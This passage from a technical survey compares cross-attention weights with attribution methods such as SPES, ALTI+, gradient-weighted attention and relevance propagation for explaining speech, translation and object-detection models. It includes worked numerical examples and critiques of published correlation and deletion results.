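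Papi and colleagues made two importance maps for every output token. The first was the SPES map of the spectrogram. For the second, they masked the encoder outputs, again 20,000 times, setting each vector to zero with a probability of 0.7. The second map leaves out the encoder, so the difference between the two should reflect context mixing.

They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each map and the attention weights over all pairs of output token and encoder position. This required three adjustments:

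- Attention has no frequency axis, and each encoder position covers a step of 40 milliseconds, so they kept only the highest SPES score in each step.
- They normalized the attention weights frame by frame, so that the positions that attract weight whatever the decoder is writing (as the finalizing tokens do in translation) would not dominate.
- They normalized the importance scores for each token, because the effects of masking vary widely between tokens.

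The last adjustment removes information about how strongly a token depended on the audio. Papi and colleagues also left out the prefix, although SPES can score it by masking earlier output tokens. Their correlations therefore measure whether attention and importance fall on the same parts of the recording, but not how much the prediction depended on the recording as a whole.

### Heads, layers and averages

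In the base model, the correlation with the spectrogram map ranged from −0.02 to 0.52 for single heads. Averaging the eight heads of each layer gave correlations of 0.11 in the first decoder layer, 0.18 in the second, 0.44 in the third, 0.55 in the fourth, 0.58 in the fifth and 0.588 in the sixth. Averaging all heads in all layers gave 0.577.

In every layer except the third, the average of the heads did better than any single head. The heads of the sixth layer had a mean correlation of 0.41, and the best had 0.52. If $n$ heads vary equally, and each correlates at $c$ with the importance map and at $r$ with the other heads, their average correlates with the map at

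$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}}$$

With $n = 8$ and $c = 0.41$, a result of 0.588 implies that $r$ is only about 0.4. Different heads therefore seem to attend to partly different audio, so a single head gives an incomplete picture even of its own layer's attention.

The low values in the first two layers need not mean that these weights are noise. In text translation, lower layers often attend to the source of the token the decoder has just read. If speech models do the same, these weights would match the previous token's importance map better than the next token's. Comparing the weights with the maps from one step earlier would test this.

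In the larger models, the best single layers were also in the upper half of the decoder, and averaging all layers gave the highest correlation or came within 0.006 of it. Averaging all layers is therefore a reasonable default when there is no way to select one. The table gives the correlations for this average. The last column is the difference between the two correlations as a percentage of the correlation at the encoder outputs.

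| Model | Task | Spectrogram | Encoder outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | English transcription | 0.577 | 0.752 | 23% |
| Small | English transcription | 0.633 | 0.706 | 10% |
| Small | Italian transcription | 0.539 | 0.594 | 9% |
| Small | English to Italian | 0.549 | 0.659 | 17% |
| Small | Italian to English | 0.485 | 0.519 | 7% |
| Large | English transcription | 0.621 | 0.718 | 14% |
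| Large | Italian transcription | 0.544 | 0.573 | 5% |
| Large | English to Italian | 0.551 | 0.683 | 19% |
| Large | Italian to English | 0.492 | 0.633 | 22% |

The last two figures for Italian recordings in the large model are probably swapped in the published results. The average at the encoder outputs is well below the best single layer (0.619) for transcription and well above it (0.553) for translation. In every other case, the average and the best single layer are within 0.02 of each other. Swapping the two figures would make both differences 14%.

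Papi and colleagues put the effect of context mixing at 6.6% to 16.7%, but that range covers only the small model. The difference is 23% for the base model and 19% for the large model on English to Italian.

Context mixing also probably does not account for the whole difference, because the two maps differ in other ways. The spectrogram map comes from masking patches of sound and keeping the maximum, while the other comes from masking whole vectors at a higher rate. How the spectrogram map is collapsed has a large effect by itself. On the base model's development data, keeping the maximum gave a correlation of 0.572 and taking the mean gave 0.459, with the same attention weights. Papi and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the maximum, since it also had the highest deletion score, but the gap of 0.11 is as large as many of the differences in the table.

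### Is it half?

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance and 52% to 75% of the relevance at the encoder outputs. These percentages are correlations, which are not shares. The square of the correlation gives the share of variance in the importance scores that a linear fit on the attention weights accounts for. By this measure, attention accounts for 24% to 40% of the variance at the spectrogram and 27% to 57% at the encoder outputs.

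Suppose a recording has 100 encoder positions, and exactly ten of them matter for each token, all equally. A map that marks five of those ten and nothing else has found half of the relevant audio, but its correlation with the true map is 0.69, which is 0.47 when squared. A map of this kind with a correlation of 0.5 would have found much less than half.

The squared figure is not a share of relevance either, because several things could make it too low or too high. SPES estimates importance from random maskings, and any noise in its scores lowers the correlation even if the attention weights are perfect. Running SPES twice on the same recording would show how closely its maps agree between runs, which would be a better upper limit than 1. Some output tokens also depend little on the audio. Fucci and colleagues found that the spectrogram maps for punctuation marks were scattered, with no clear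 peak. Normalization stretches these weak maps to the same scale as the others, so attention is compared with scores that are probably close to noise.

On the other hand, part of the agreement may have little to do with the particular model. In transcription, words come out in the order the speaker said them, so any sensible map has high values along a diagonal from the first word to the last. A map built by assuming a constant speaking rate would also have some positive correlation with SPES. Without such a baseline, it's hard to say how much of the 0.588 comes from what attention captures about the decoder.

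Even the best correlation at the encoder outputs, 0.752, leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, and context mixing in the encoder can't be the reason. Part of the gap is probably due to Papi and colleagues' use of plain weights, which don't reflect the lengths of the vectors they multiply. Later decoder layers can also amplify or discard what an earlier layer took from a position.

### Deletion scores and cost

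Papi and colleagues also ran the deletion test on the base model. The attention weights scored 41.2, the SPES map with only a time axis scored 52.9, and the full SPES map scored 91.3. Most of the gap between the attention weights and the full map comes from frequency, which attention weights can't represent. Zeroing a moment of the recording mainly damages the words spoken then, whereas zeroing the most informative frequencies can damage every word at once. The fair comparison is with the time-only map, which still scores almost 12 points higher than the attention weights.

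In this test, Fucci and colleagues rank the audio for the sentence as a whole because an error in one word can change the words after it. A map that highlights the right audio but assigns it to the wrong words could therefore get the same score as a correct one. The deletion scores are evidence about which audio mattered, while the correlations also depend on which token it mattered for.

*Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why we should worry about whether attention is faithful when there are already methods for measuring importance. For speech models, one answer is that attention weights take far less time to compute. On a single GPU, Papi and colleagues took about 2.5 minutes to generate the transcripts and extract the attention weights for the base model, and about 27 hours to compute the importance maps, some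 650 times as long. For the large model, the same steps took 3 to 6.5 minutes and six to eight days. Papi and colleagues recommend using attention as an additional signal that takes little compute, not as a substitute for attribution.

### Timestamps

Many tools use cross-attention, often from a single decoder layer or head, to estimate when each word was spoken. Papi and colleagues suggest that averaging over layers, and especially over heads, may make these estimates more robust. Their results make this plausible, but they didn't test it against actual word times.

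Agreement with an importance map is a poor substitute for that comparison. In the example with 100 positions, suppose the ten important ones cover the 400 milliseconds in which the speaker said the word. If attention puts all its weight on one position inside the word, the timestamp is right, but the correlation is only 0.30. If attention spreads evenly over ten positions that start 200 milliseconds too late, the correlation is 0.44. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that the timestamps are wrong, and the head with the highest correlation may not give the best ones. It is better to choose a head by testing it on recordings with known word times.

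The importance maps do suggest where errors are likely. Fucci and colleagues compared SPES maps with word times from Gentle, a program that matches a transcript to its audio, and found that the average score was significantly higher inside a word's time span than outside it. So for most words, the model uses audio from around the time the word is spoken. The word "years" was an exception. Its spectrogram maps were scattered, and Fucci and colleagues think the model often predicts it from a number that it has just written. The decoder may therefore have needed little of the audio where "years" was spoken. The attention weights still add up to 1 and have a maximum somewhere, so a tool that reads off the maximum will report a time for "years" just as it does for any other word.

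## How can importance be traced through every layer to the source and the prefix?

Attention weights and vector lengths describe one decoder layer at a time, and they score encoder outputs, each of which mixes information from several words. To measure a source word's importance, we have to follow its information through the encoder, into every decoder layer, and from one decoder position to the next. Ideally, the same procedure also scores the prefix on the same scale.

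ALTI scores a token by how close its transformed vector lies to the layer's output. In a decoder-only model, the source and the output written so far form a single sequence, so *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) could apply ALTI to the whole input at once. An encoder-decoder has two sequences that meet in cross-attention, and Ferrando and colleagues extended ALTI to this case as ALTI+.

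### Splitting one decoder layer

ALTI+ treats the decoder's self-attention like an encoder layer. At step $t$, the block's output is a sum of transformed vectors, one per prefix token. The vector for the latest token, $y_{t-1}$, includes the residual. ALTI's distance measure turns these vectors into shares $a_{t0}, \dots, a_{t,t-1}$ that add up to 1.

Cross-attention needs one change. Its residual carries the decoder's own state and not one of the encoder outputs, so ALTI+ gives it a separate share. With the normalization written as a linear map $L$ and a constant $\epsilon$, the output of the block is

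$$\widetilde{y}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{J} L\big(F_t(e_j)\big) + L\big(\widetilde{y}^{\,s}_t\big) + \epsilon$$

The same distance measure then gives a share $c_{tj}$ for each of the $J$ encoder outputs and a share $r_t$ for the residual, and these $J+1$ shares add up to 1.

In an invented example with two dimensions and no constant, the transformed vectors are (1, 0.5) for the encoder output at "job", (0, 0) for the end-of-sentence token and (2, 2.5) for the residual. Their sum is (3, 3), with a Manhattan length of 6. Their distances from the sum are 4.5, 6 and 1.5, so their shares are 25%, 0% and 75%. The end-of-sentence token's share is zero even if its attention weight is large, because the distance of a zero vector from the sum equals the sum's length, which is ALTI's cutoff.

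The residual's share belongs to the whole prefix. ALTI+ divides it in the proportions found in self-attention, so prefix position $j$ gets $r_t\, a_{tj}$. If self-attention took 20% from the start token and 80% from the last word written, the residual's 75% becomes 15% and 60%. Every decoder position now has one row of shares, covering all the encoder outputs and all the prefix positions up to its own.

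### Accumulating over the layers

From the second decoder layer on, the vectors at the prefix positions also carry source information from earlier cross-attention. ALTI+ accounts for this with rollout, which uses matrix multiplication to add up the paths between two tokens.

Let $C^{\text{enc}}$ be the encoder's matrix product, with one row per encoder output and one column per source token. For decoder layer $l$, let $C^l_{\text{src}}$ hold the shares of the encoder outputs and $C^l_{\text{pre}}$ the shares of the prefix positions. The source scores after the first layer are

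$$R^1_{\text{src}} = C^1_{\text{src}}\, C^{\text{enc}}$$

and each later layer adds its own share of the source to what the prefix positions already carried:

$$R^l_{\text{src}} = C^l_{\text{pre}}\, R^{l-1}_{\text{src}} + C^l_{\text{src}}\, C^{\text{enc}}$$

The prefix scores come from the paths that never touch the source. With $D$ decoder layers they are

$$R_{\text{pre}} = C^D_{\text{pre}} \cdots C^1_{\text{pre}}$$

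An invented model with two source tokens and two decoder layers illustrates the arithmetic. The decoder has read a start token (position 1) and one word (position 2), and it predicts the next word from position 2. The first encoder output takes 0.6 from the first source token and 0.4 from the second, and the second encoder output takes 0.3 and 0.7. The decoder shares are as follows.

| | Encoder output 1 | Encoder output 2 | Prefix position 1 | Prefix position 2 |
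|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 2, position 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Multiplying the source shares of layer 1 by the encoder matrix gives the source content of each prefix position:

$$\text{position 1: } 0.4\,(0.6,\,0.4) + 0.1\,(0.3,\,0.7) = (0.27,\,0.23)$$

$$\text{position 2: } 0.1\,(0.6,\,0.4) + 0.5\,(0.3,\,0.7) = (0.21,\,0.39)$$

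In layer 2, position 2 takes $0.2\,(0.6, 0.4) + 0.3\,(0.3, 0.7) = (0.21, 0.29)$ directly from the source. It also takes 0.1 of the layer 1 output at position 1 and 0.4 of the layer 1 output at position 2, which adds $0.1\,(0.27, 0.23) + 0.4\,(0.21, 0.39) = (0.111, 0.179)$. The source scores are the sum, (0.321, 0.469). The prefix scores are $0.1\,(0.5, 0) + 0.4\,(0.1, 0.3) = (0.09, 0.12)$.

The four scores add up to 1, and the source gets 79% of the total. The last layer took only half of its input directly from the source, but the prefix positions that supplied the other half already carried more source than prefix information. Someone who looked only at the last layer would conclude that the source and the prefix mattered equally.

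The encoder matrix changes how the credit is divided among the source words but not their total. Without it, the two source positions in this example get 0.28 and 0.51, which also add up to 0.79. Multiplying by the matrix moves 0.04 from the second word to the first because the second encoder output contains some of the first word.

### What the source share depends on

The source scores add up to the source share, which *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (2024) uses to track speech translation models during training. Nourbakhsh and colleagues note that other researchers have used ALTI+ scores to detect hallucinated translations.

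The share depends on the depth of the decoder as well as on how each layer behaves. If every position in every layer takes a fraction $c$ from the encoder outputs, the share after $D$ layers is

$$1 - (1-c)^D$$

With $c = 0.2$, this is 74% for six layers and 93% for twelve. Source shares are therefore hard to compare between models of different depth. Comparing two sentences, or two steps of one sentence, in the same model avoids this problem.

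ALTI+ also only partly traces indirect effects. In the Dutch sentence, the decoder's vector at "leraar" contains source information from cross-attention, and ALTI+ credits "teacher" with whatever part of that information reaches the next prediction. But ALTI+ counts the embedding of "leraar" as prefix information, even if the model wrote the word only because of "teacher". In the French example, "nurse" would therefore still get too little credit for the feminine ending.

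### Two checks on the cross-attention step

Ferrando and colleagues compared the shares $c_{tj}$ with human word alignments on 508 German–English sentence pairs. They used the fifth of six decoder layers because earlier work found that the second-to-last layer tends to learn word alignment. These are the means and standard deviations of the alignment error rates over models trained from five random starting points.

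| Method | Alignment error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 ± 1.7 |
| Vector lengths | 41.4 ± 1.4 |
| Vector lengths with normalization and residual | 42.5 ± 0.8 |
| ALTI+ cross-attention shares | 38.8 ± 1.3 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison. Both score the same transformed vectors, one by their length and the other by their distance from the output, and distance does almost four points better. The first two averages match to the decimal those Kobayashi and colleagues published for their own models. If Ferrando and colleagues took them from there, differences in training or scoring could explain part of the gap between them and the last two rows.

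The 38.8% error rate is also close to the 39.3% that Ferrando and Costa-jussà got by deleting the attention weights on the finalizing tokens. ALTI+ gives the end-of-sentence token almost no importance, so its improvement over raw attention may come mostly from discounting that token.

The test evaluates only the scores for encoder outputs in a single layer, before ALTI+ multiplies by the encoder matrix or accumulates contributions across layers. It does not evaluate the prefix scores. Like any comparison with human alignments, it measures plausibility.

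The second check is whether the decoder attends to finalizing tokens in order to skip the source. Ferrando and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the attention weight on the end-of-sentence token and the residual's share in cross-attention. The correlation was high in almost every layer and highest in the last ones, which they take as a demonstration that these tokens let the model skip the source.

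Some of this correlation follows from the arithmetic. In the two-dimensional example, if half the attention weight on "job" moves to the end-of-sentence token, the vector from "job" shrinks to (0.5, 0.25) while the residual stays the same, so the residual's share rises from 75% to 86%. This will happen whenever the end-of-sentence token has a near-zero value vector, so the correlation mostly confirms the earlier finding about value vectors. It also shows that the effect is large enough to appear in most layers of a trained model, where other heads and words could have compensated for it.

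A layer that skips the source can still use it through the residual. In the upper layers, where the correlation was highest, the residual already carries source information from the layers below. The ALTI+ recursion accounts for this, but the residual's share alone does not.

### No explanation for a particular word

ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward networks in both the encoder and the decoder, as ALTI does in the encoder. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, similarly criticizes attention rollout for assuming that information flows linearly and ignoring nonlinear transformations.

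Ferrando and colleagues name another limitation, which is that ALTI+ stops at the last decoder vector and leaves out the softmax that turns this vector into probabilities. At the step where the model wrote "zijn" (his), ALTI+ produces one map, which would be the same for "haar" (her) or any other word in the vocabulary. The map can show which tokens shaped the decoder's state but not which of them favoured the masculine form. Ding and colleagues' objection to attention weights therefore also applies to ALTI+.

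ALTI+ scores also can't be negative, so a source word that made the chosen word less likely still gets a positive score or zero. The scores add up to 1 even when the model gave two words almost the same probability.

Later work traces the logit of one word instead. Apart from a constant, the logit is the dot product of the last decoder vector with a learned vector for that word. If the last decoder vector is a sum of parts, each part therefore contributes a number to the logit. ALTI-Logit traces these contributions back to the input, using ALTI to account for mixing in the intermediate layers. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) used ALTI-Logit to measure how far language models rely on the relevant context when they translate ambiguous pronouns. It also used input erasure, because explanation methods often disagree.

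Layer-wise relevance propagation also starts from a logit and redistributes it backwards through the network, keeping the total the same at each layer, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. Elementwise activation functions pass their relevance through unchanged. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and normalization divides by an input-dependent quantity, so each needs its own rule. Some variants also skip the feed-forward blocks. According to Ferrando and colleagues, earlier translation studies with this technique had reported source and prefix contributions only as averages over a dataset, not for each prediction.

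### Weighting attention by gradients

A simpler way to make the map depend on the word is to weight the attention by its gradient. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, did this for several kinds of Transformer. Let $A^h$ be the attention matrix of head $h$ in some layer and $s_t$ the number to explain, such as the logit of one word. The weighted matrix is

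$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial A^h} \odot A^h\right)^{+}$$

where $+$ replaces negative entries by zero.

The product in the brackets has a simple meaning for cross-attention. Let $F^h_t(e_j)$ be the part of $F_t(e_j)$ that comes from head $h$, and let $g$ be the gradient of $s_t$ with respect to the sum of these vectors. The head's vector is proportional to its weight, so

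$$\alpha^h_{tj}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial \alpha^h_{tj}} = g \cdot F^h_t(e_j)$$

This is input × gradient applied to the vector that the head moves. Like vector length, it gives a near-zero score to an end-of-sentence token with a tiny value vector. Unlike vector length, it also accounts for whether the vector pushes towards the chosen word, although setting negative values to zero discards the evidence against that word.

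Chefer and colleagues keep three tables of relevance scores. $R^{ee}$ relates encoder positions to source tokens, $R^{dd}$ relates decoder positions to decoder tokens, and $R^{de}$ relates decoder positions to source tokens. The first two start as identity matrices and the third starts at zero. Each encoder layer applies

$$R^{ee} \leftarrow R^{ee} + \bar{A}\,R^{ee}$$

and each decoder self-attention block applies the same update to both decoder tables:

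$$R^{dd} \leftarrow R^{dd} + \bar{A}\,R^{dd}, \qquad R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + \bar{A}\,R^{de}$$

The second of these does the job of $C^l_{\text{pre}} R^{l-1}_{\text{src}}$ in ALTI+, since it passes on the source information that other decoder positions have already collected. Cross-attention then adds new source information:

$$R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + (\bar{R}^{dd})^{T}\,\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ee}$$

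The bars on $R^{dd}$ and $R^{ee}$ denote a normalization. Without it, the identity matrix would dominate the tables, because gradients are usually small. Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity, rescale each row of the remainder to add up to 1, and add the identity back. A token and its context then count equally. This resembles the fixed 50% that Abnar and Zuidema assigned to the residual connection, but it applies to a whole stack of layers. Under this rule, at least half of every encoder output's importance goes to its own token. ALTI measured 41% and 47% in two translation models, so the assumption isn't far off for those, but the method doesn't check it for other models.

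The two decoder tables also have no common scale. Cross-attention never reduces the scores in $R^{dd}$, however much the decoder takes from the source, so, unlike with ALTI+, adding up the tables doesn't give the source's share of importance.

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, object that Chefer and colleagues define the cross-attention rule without justifying it. They argue that the attention map already reflects how the two inputs interact. Their own rule, with the same positive gradients, is

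$$R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + \bar{A}\,R^{ee}$$

This has the same structure as the ALTI+ recursion, which multiplies the source part of a layer only by the encoder matrix.

The transposed matrix in the original rule would cause a further problem in translation. A causal mask lets each decoder position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so $R^{dd}$ has zeros above the diagonal. Transposing it moves the zeros below the diagonal, and the rule then credits each prefix position with source information that later positions collected through cross-attention. Chefer and colleagues say that their method applies to translation models, but the encoder-decoder they tested was an object detector, whose decoder has no causal mask.

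The gradient has to start from some $s_t$, and the choice matters here as it does for saliency. Cui and colleagues used a version of their rule that keeps negative gradients to explain the answers of LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. The maps for the logit of a single answer were hard to interpret. When they used the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" for the question "is there a zebra?", the zebra supported "yes" and an elephant in the same picture supported "no". They show only a handful of pictures, but the result fits Yin and Neubig's argument for contrastive explanations.

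Heads can also be weighted without gradients. *Listening with Attention* (2026) introduces LEAF-X, a method for speech recognition models such as Whisper. It gives more weight to cross-attention that concentrates on a few audio frames, combines the layers by rollout and can reweight them after light causal checks. Concentration is a doubtful sign of relevance, because a head can effectively ignore the source by putting nearly all its weight on one uninformative position. Text translation models often do this, and if speech models do too, the causal checks would have to catch it. For each output token, the LEAF-X scores over the audio add up to 1, so the method assigns no importance to the prefix.

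### Object detectors

Chefer and colleagues' test used DETR, an object detector whose encoder processes an image and whose decoder outputs objects instead of words. Each decoder position holds an object query, a learned vector that the decoder turns into one bounding box and one class label. The queries start out the same for every image, so all information about a particular image must reach the decoder through cross-attention. The residual connection can carry information from earlier layers and other queries, but there is no text prefix, and so no word like "ladies" that makes "gentlemen" likely whatever the source contains. Cross-attention should therefore explain a detector better than it explains a translation model.

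Chefer and colleagues turned each object's relevance map into a segmentation mask and compared it with the object's true outline in 5,000 images. They kept detections with a class probability above 50% and used Otsu's method, which picks a threshold automatically, to separate the object from the background. Their method reached an average precision of 13.1 out of 100, compared with 5.6 for the last layer's raw cross-attention and 0.1 for attention rollout. They had to lower the overlap required for a match from the usual 0.5 to 0.2 because the masks often had holes.

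Their ablations suggest that the gradients matter more than the trace through the encoder. With the two self-attention matrices removed from the cross-attention rule, so that each layer added only $\bar{A}$, average precision was still 11.5. Without the normalization, it was 11.7.

Cui and colleagues repeated the test with Otsu's threshold and again with 0.3 times that value, and found that the ranking of the methods depends on the threshold. ODAM in the table is another gradient method for detectors.

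| Method | Average precision, Otsu's threshold | Average precision, 0.3 × threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Cui and colleagues, positive gradients | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| Cui and colleagues, absolute gradients | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Cui and colleagues, positive gradients with normalization | 13.2 | 7.3 |
| ODAM | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Adding a normalization like Chefer and colleagues' to the simpler rule raised the score at the standard threshold but lowered it at the other. Cui and colleagues conclude that the normalization adds noise and that Otsu's method happens to favour noisy maps. They chose the factor of 0.3 because the resulting masks looked most like the maps, so the second column isn't based on an independent standard either.

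Chefer and colleagues' main example of noise is a faint highlight on a second cat in the map for the first one. It may be noise, but the encoder mixes information between image regions, so the detector may have used one cat to recognize the other. The picture and the mask score can't show which is true. Blanking out the second cat and rerunning the detector would be a much better test. They ran deletion tests, but on LXMERT and other models without this encoder-decoder design. When they removed image regions from LXMERT's input, starting with the highest-scoring, their method had a small advantage over raw attention, with an area under the accuracy curve of 51.1 against 54.2 (lower is better).

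Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, went back to plain cross-attention weights and tested them on five detectors of the DETR family. For each object, EIVE finds the query in the last decoder layer whose predicted class and box best match the object, then collects that query's cross-attention from all six layers. It weights each layer by the class probability at that layer times the overlap between the predicted box and the target box. Then it takes both the weighted arithmetic mean and the weighted geometric mean of the layers, and combines them:

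$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{arith}} \odot S_{\text{geom}}}$$

The geometric mean favours regions with high values in several layers. With two equally weighted layers, a region with values 0.4 and 0.4 scores 0.4, while a region with values 0.8 and 0.001 scores about 0.03, even though its arithmetic mean is almost the same.

Xiang and colleagues tested faithfulness by inserting or deleting image regions in order of their scores and measuring the detector's confidence in the class. On the COCO images, EIVE had the best insertion score for three of the five detectors, and VPS, a perturbation method, did better on the other two. EIVE had the best deletion score only for DETR itself, though the differences on the other four were small. For DETR, it took 0.04 seconds per object, compared with 0.17 for ODAM and 63 for VPS. Plain cross-attention therefore matched, nearly matched or beat much slower methods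 on a test that changes the input. Attention weights did worse in speech recognition. The difference may be because the detectors have no prefix, but the two sets of experiments have too little in common to establish this.

Fusing the layers added little to faithfulness. For DETR, the insertion score was 0.224 with the last layer alone and 0.229 with all six.

These results cover only objects that the detector found correctly, with both confidence and overlap above 0.5. The layer weights also use the true box, so EIVE favours the layers where the detector was nearly right. For wrong detections, Xiang and colleagues show a few examples of the last layer's attention. In one, DETR labelled a person as a bed while attending to the quilt and the pillow.

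They also added a training term that penalizes a query for attending far outside its object's box. For Deformable DETR with larger images, detection precision rose from 0.382 to 0.396, and the share of the map inside the true box rose from 79% to 94%. That share is no longer evidence of a good explanation, because the training term directly rewards it. The insertion score is a fairer measure, and it rose from 0.327 to 0.357.

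## When does a model rely on the source, and when on what it has already written?

ALTI+ measures the source's share of the combined contribution of source and prefix. Two years earlier, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) computed the same kind of share with layerwise relevance propagation in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. They studied how this share changes within a sentence, with the amount of training data, and during training.

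### Dividing one logit among all the inputs

Voita and colleagues propagate relevance back from the logit of the token that the model ranks first, with each neuron dividing its relevance among the neurons that fed it. If $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, the conservation principle requires

$$s_t = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

The relevance scores of the inputs add up to the logit, so each can be expressed as a proportion of the total. Integrated gradients scores also have a fixed total, but they can be negative and so don't work as shares.

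A redistribution rule determines how much relevance each input gets. Suppose neuron $j$ adds up the terms $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and let $z^+$ be $z$ with negative values replaced by zero. Leaving out the bias, the rule that Voita and colleagues use is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}$$

Under the positive-only rule, three inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron with relevance 1 get 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A more general version also distributes relevance over the negative terms. With equal weight on both signs, the inputs would get 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, so the input with the negative contribution would score highest. Voita and colleagues tried this and judged the patterns in the resulting heatmaps unreasonable, so they chose the positive-only rule for its plausibility, not because it passed a test of faithfulness.

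Unlike ALTI+, the method passes through the feed-forward networks, because the rule applies directly to linear layers. Three operations don't fit the rule: the softmax inside attention, the normalization and the residual connections. For an operation $f$ with $n$ inputs, Voita and colleagues use a first-order approximation around zero to define the terms,

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f_j(\mathbf{0}) + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\, x_i$$

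and then apply the same rule. Because relevance also passes through the softmax, a source token can get credit for its effect on the attention weights as well as for the vector it supplies.

A decoder layer has two inputs, the layer below and the encoder outputs, so part of the relevance leaks to the encoder at every layer. Suppose a decoder has two layers and the logit is scaled to 1. The top layer sends 0.4 to the encoder outputs and 0.6 down. The bottom layer sends 0.2 of that 0.6 to the encoder outputs, and the other 0.4 reaches the prefix embeddings. The encoder has then received 0.6 in total, and the method propagates this through the encoder layers to the source tokens. A token's relevance is the sum over the dimensions of its embedding, and at every step

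$$\sum_{i=1}^{J} R_t(x_i) + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} R_t(y_k) = 1$$

The first sum is the source share. It equals 1 for the first output token by definition, because the start token doesn't count as part of the prefix here.

### From the first word to the last

Voita and colleagues trained Transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers on random samples of 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs from an English–French dataset. Most of their results come from the model trained on 1 million pairs. They averaged each result over 1,000 sentence pairs with the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 and 23 tokens, so that they could compare the pairs position by position. Other lengths showed the same patterns.

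A companion blog post, *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, gives another reason for averaging, which is that relevance propagation can be inaccurate for individual predictions. It can underestimate small contributions and give different tokens nearly the same score. The post only compares the source share between conditions and makes no claim about what that share usually is. This evidence doesn't support a relevance map for one pronoun, such as the "zijn" in the Dutch example.

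The source's share of the attribution falls as the output grows. Voita and colleagues expected this because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to translate next, and the model has to do more to keep the sentence fluent. The share drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Whether a sentence is complete depends a good deal on what the model has already written.

They also measured how widely the source relevance spreads, using its entropy:

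$$H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{J} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{R_t(x_i)}{\sum_k R_t(x_k)}$$

Entropy is low when a few source tokens get most of the relevance. It rises until the model has written about two thirds of the translation and then falls, except at the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token, where it is very high. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) reports a similar curve for large language models translating from Chinese into English, where entropy rises until about the 150th output position and then falls.

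### What a different prefix does

In forced decoding, the researcher chooses the prefix, and the source share depends on that choice. Voita and colleagues compared prefixes from the reference translation, from the model's own output and from unrelated sentences in the target language. The model's own prefixes gave a higher source share and lower entropy than the reference prefixes. They suggest that the model's translations are simpler, with fewer rare words and less reordering. A study that uses forced decoding on human translations may therefore understate how much the model relies on the source when it translates freely.

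Unrelated prefixes had a much larger effect. Even one random token at the start lowered the source's share of relevance at all later positions, and the source relevance stayed widely spread. Voita and colleagues describe this as the model falling into a hallucination mode, in which it continues the prefix as a language model would and ignores the source. But the experiment measures only how relevance is distributed, not whether the words the model preferred were unrelated to the source.

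They suspected that training contributes to the problem. During teacher forcing, the prefix is always a correct translation, whereas in use it may contain the model's own errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Minimum risk training avoids it by scoring whole translations that the model produces:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})} \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{y}}} P(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\mid\mathbf{x},\theta)\,\Delta(\tilde{\mathbf{y}},\mathbf{y})$$

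Here $\Delta$ is the negative BLEU score of a sampled translation $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$ against the reference $\mathbf{y}$. Training lowers this risk by making good translations more probable. Voita and colleagues sampled 50 translations per sentence, added the reference, and fine-tuned an ordinary model this way for about one epoch. For comparison, they trained other models with word dropout, which replaces 10% of the tokens on one side with random ones.

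With random prefixes, the model after minimum risk training had the highest source share and the most concentrated source relevance. Word dropout on the target side also raised the source share, while word dropout on the source side lowered it, as expected if a model relies less on an input that is often wrong in training. With the model's own prefixes, minimum risk training and target-side dropout again raised the share, but only minimum risk training lowered the entropy of the source relevance, and target-side dropout increased it. A higher source share therefore doesn't imply that the model is more certain which source words matter.

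### More data and longer training

Voita and colleagues found that models trained on more sentence pairs had higher source shares and lower entropy. Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, used the same method but found that, for English–French, models trained on fewer sentence pairs had higher source shares. They had first pretrained their encoders and decoders as language models on text in each language, whereas Voita and colleagues compared models that differed only in the amount of parallel data. This may explain the disagreement, though neither study tested it. Tourni and Wijaya's English–French model reached a BLEU score of 31 with only 22,000 sentence pairs, so it had evidently learned a great deal before it saw any translations.

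They also found that back-translation, which trains a model on its own translations of ordinary text, raised the source share for English–French but lowered it for English–Gujarati. However, the Gujarati models scored below 3 BLEU, so they could barely translate, and their source shares are weak evidence about how models translate.

Within a single training run, the share doesn't move steadily in one direction. Voita and colleagues distinguish these stages:

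| Stage | Source share | Entropy of source relevance | Entropy of prefix relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls | falls | falls |
| 2 | rises | rises | rises |
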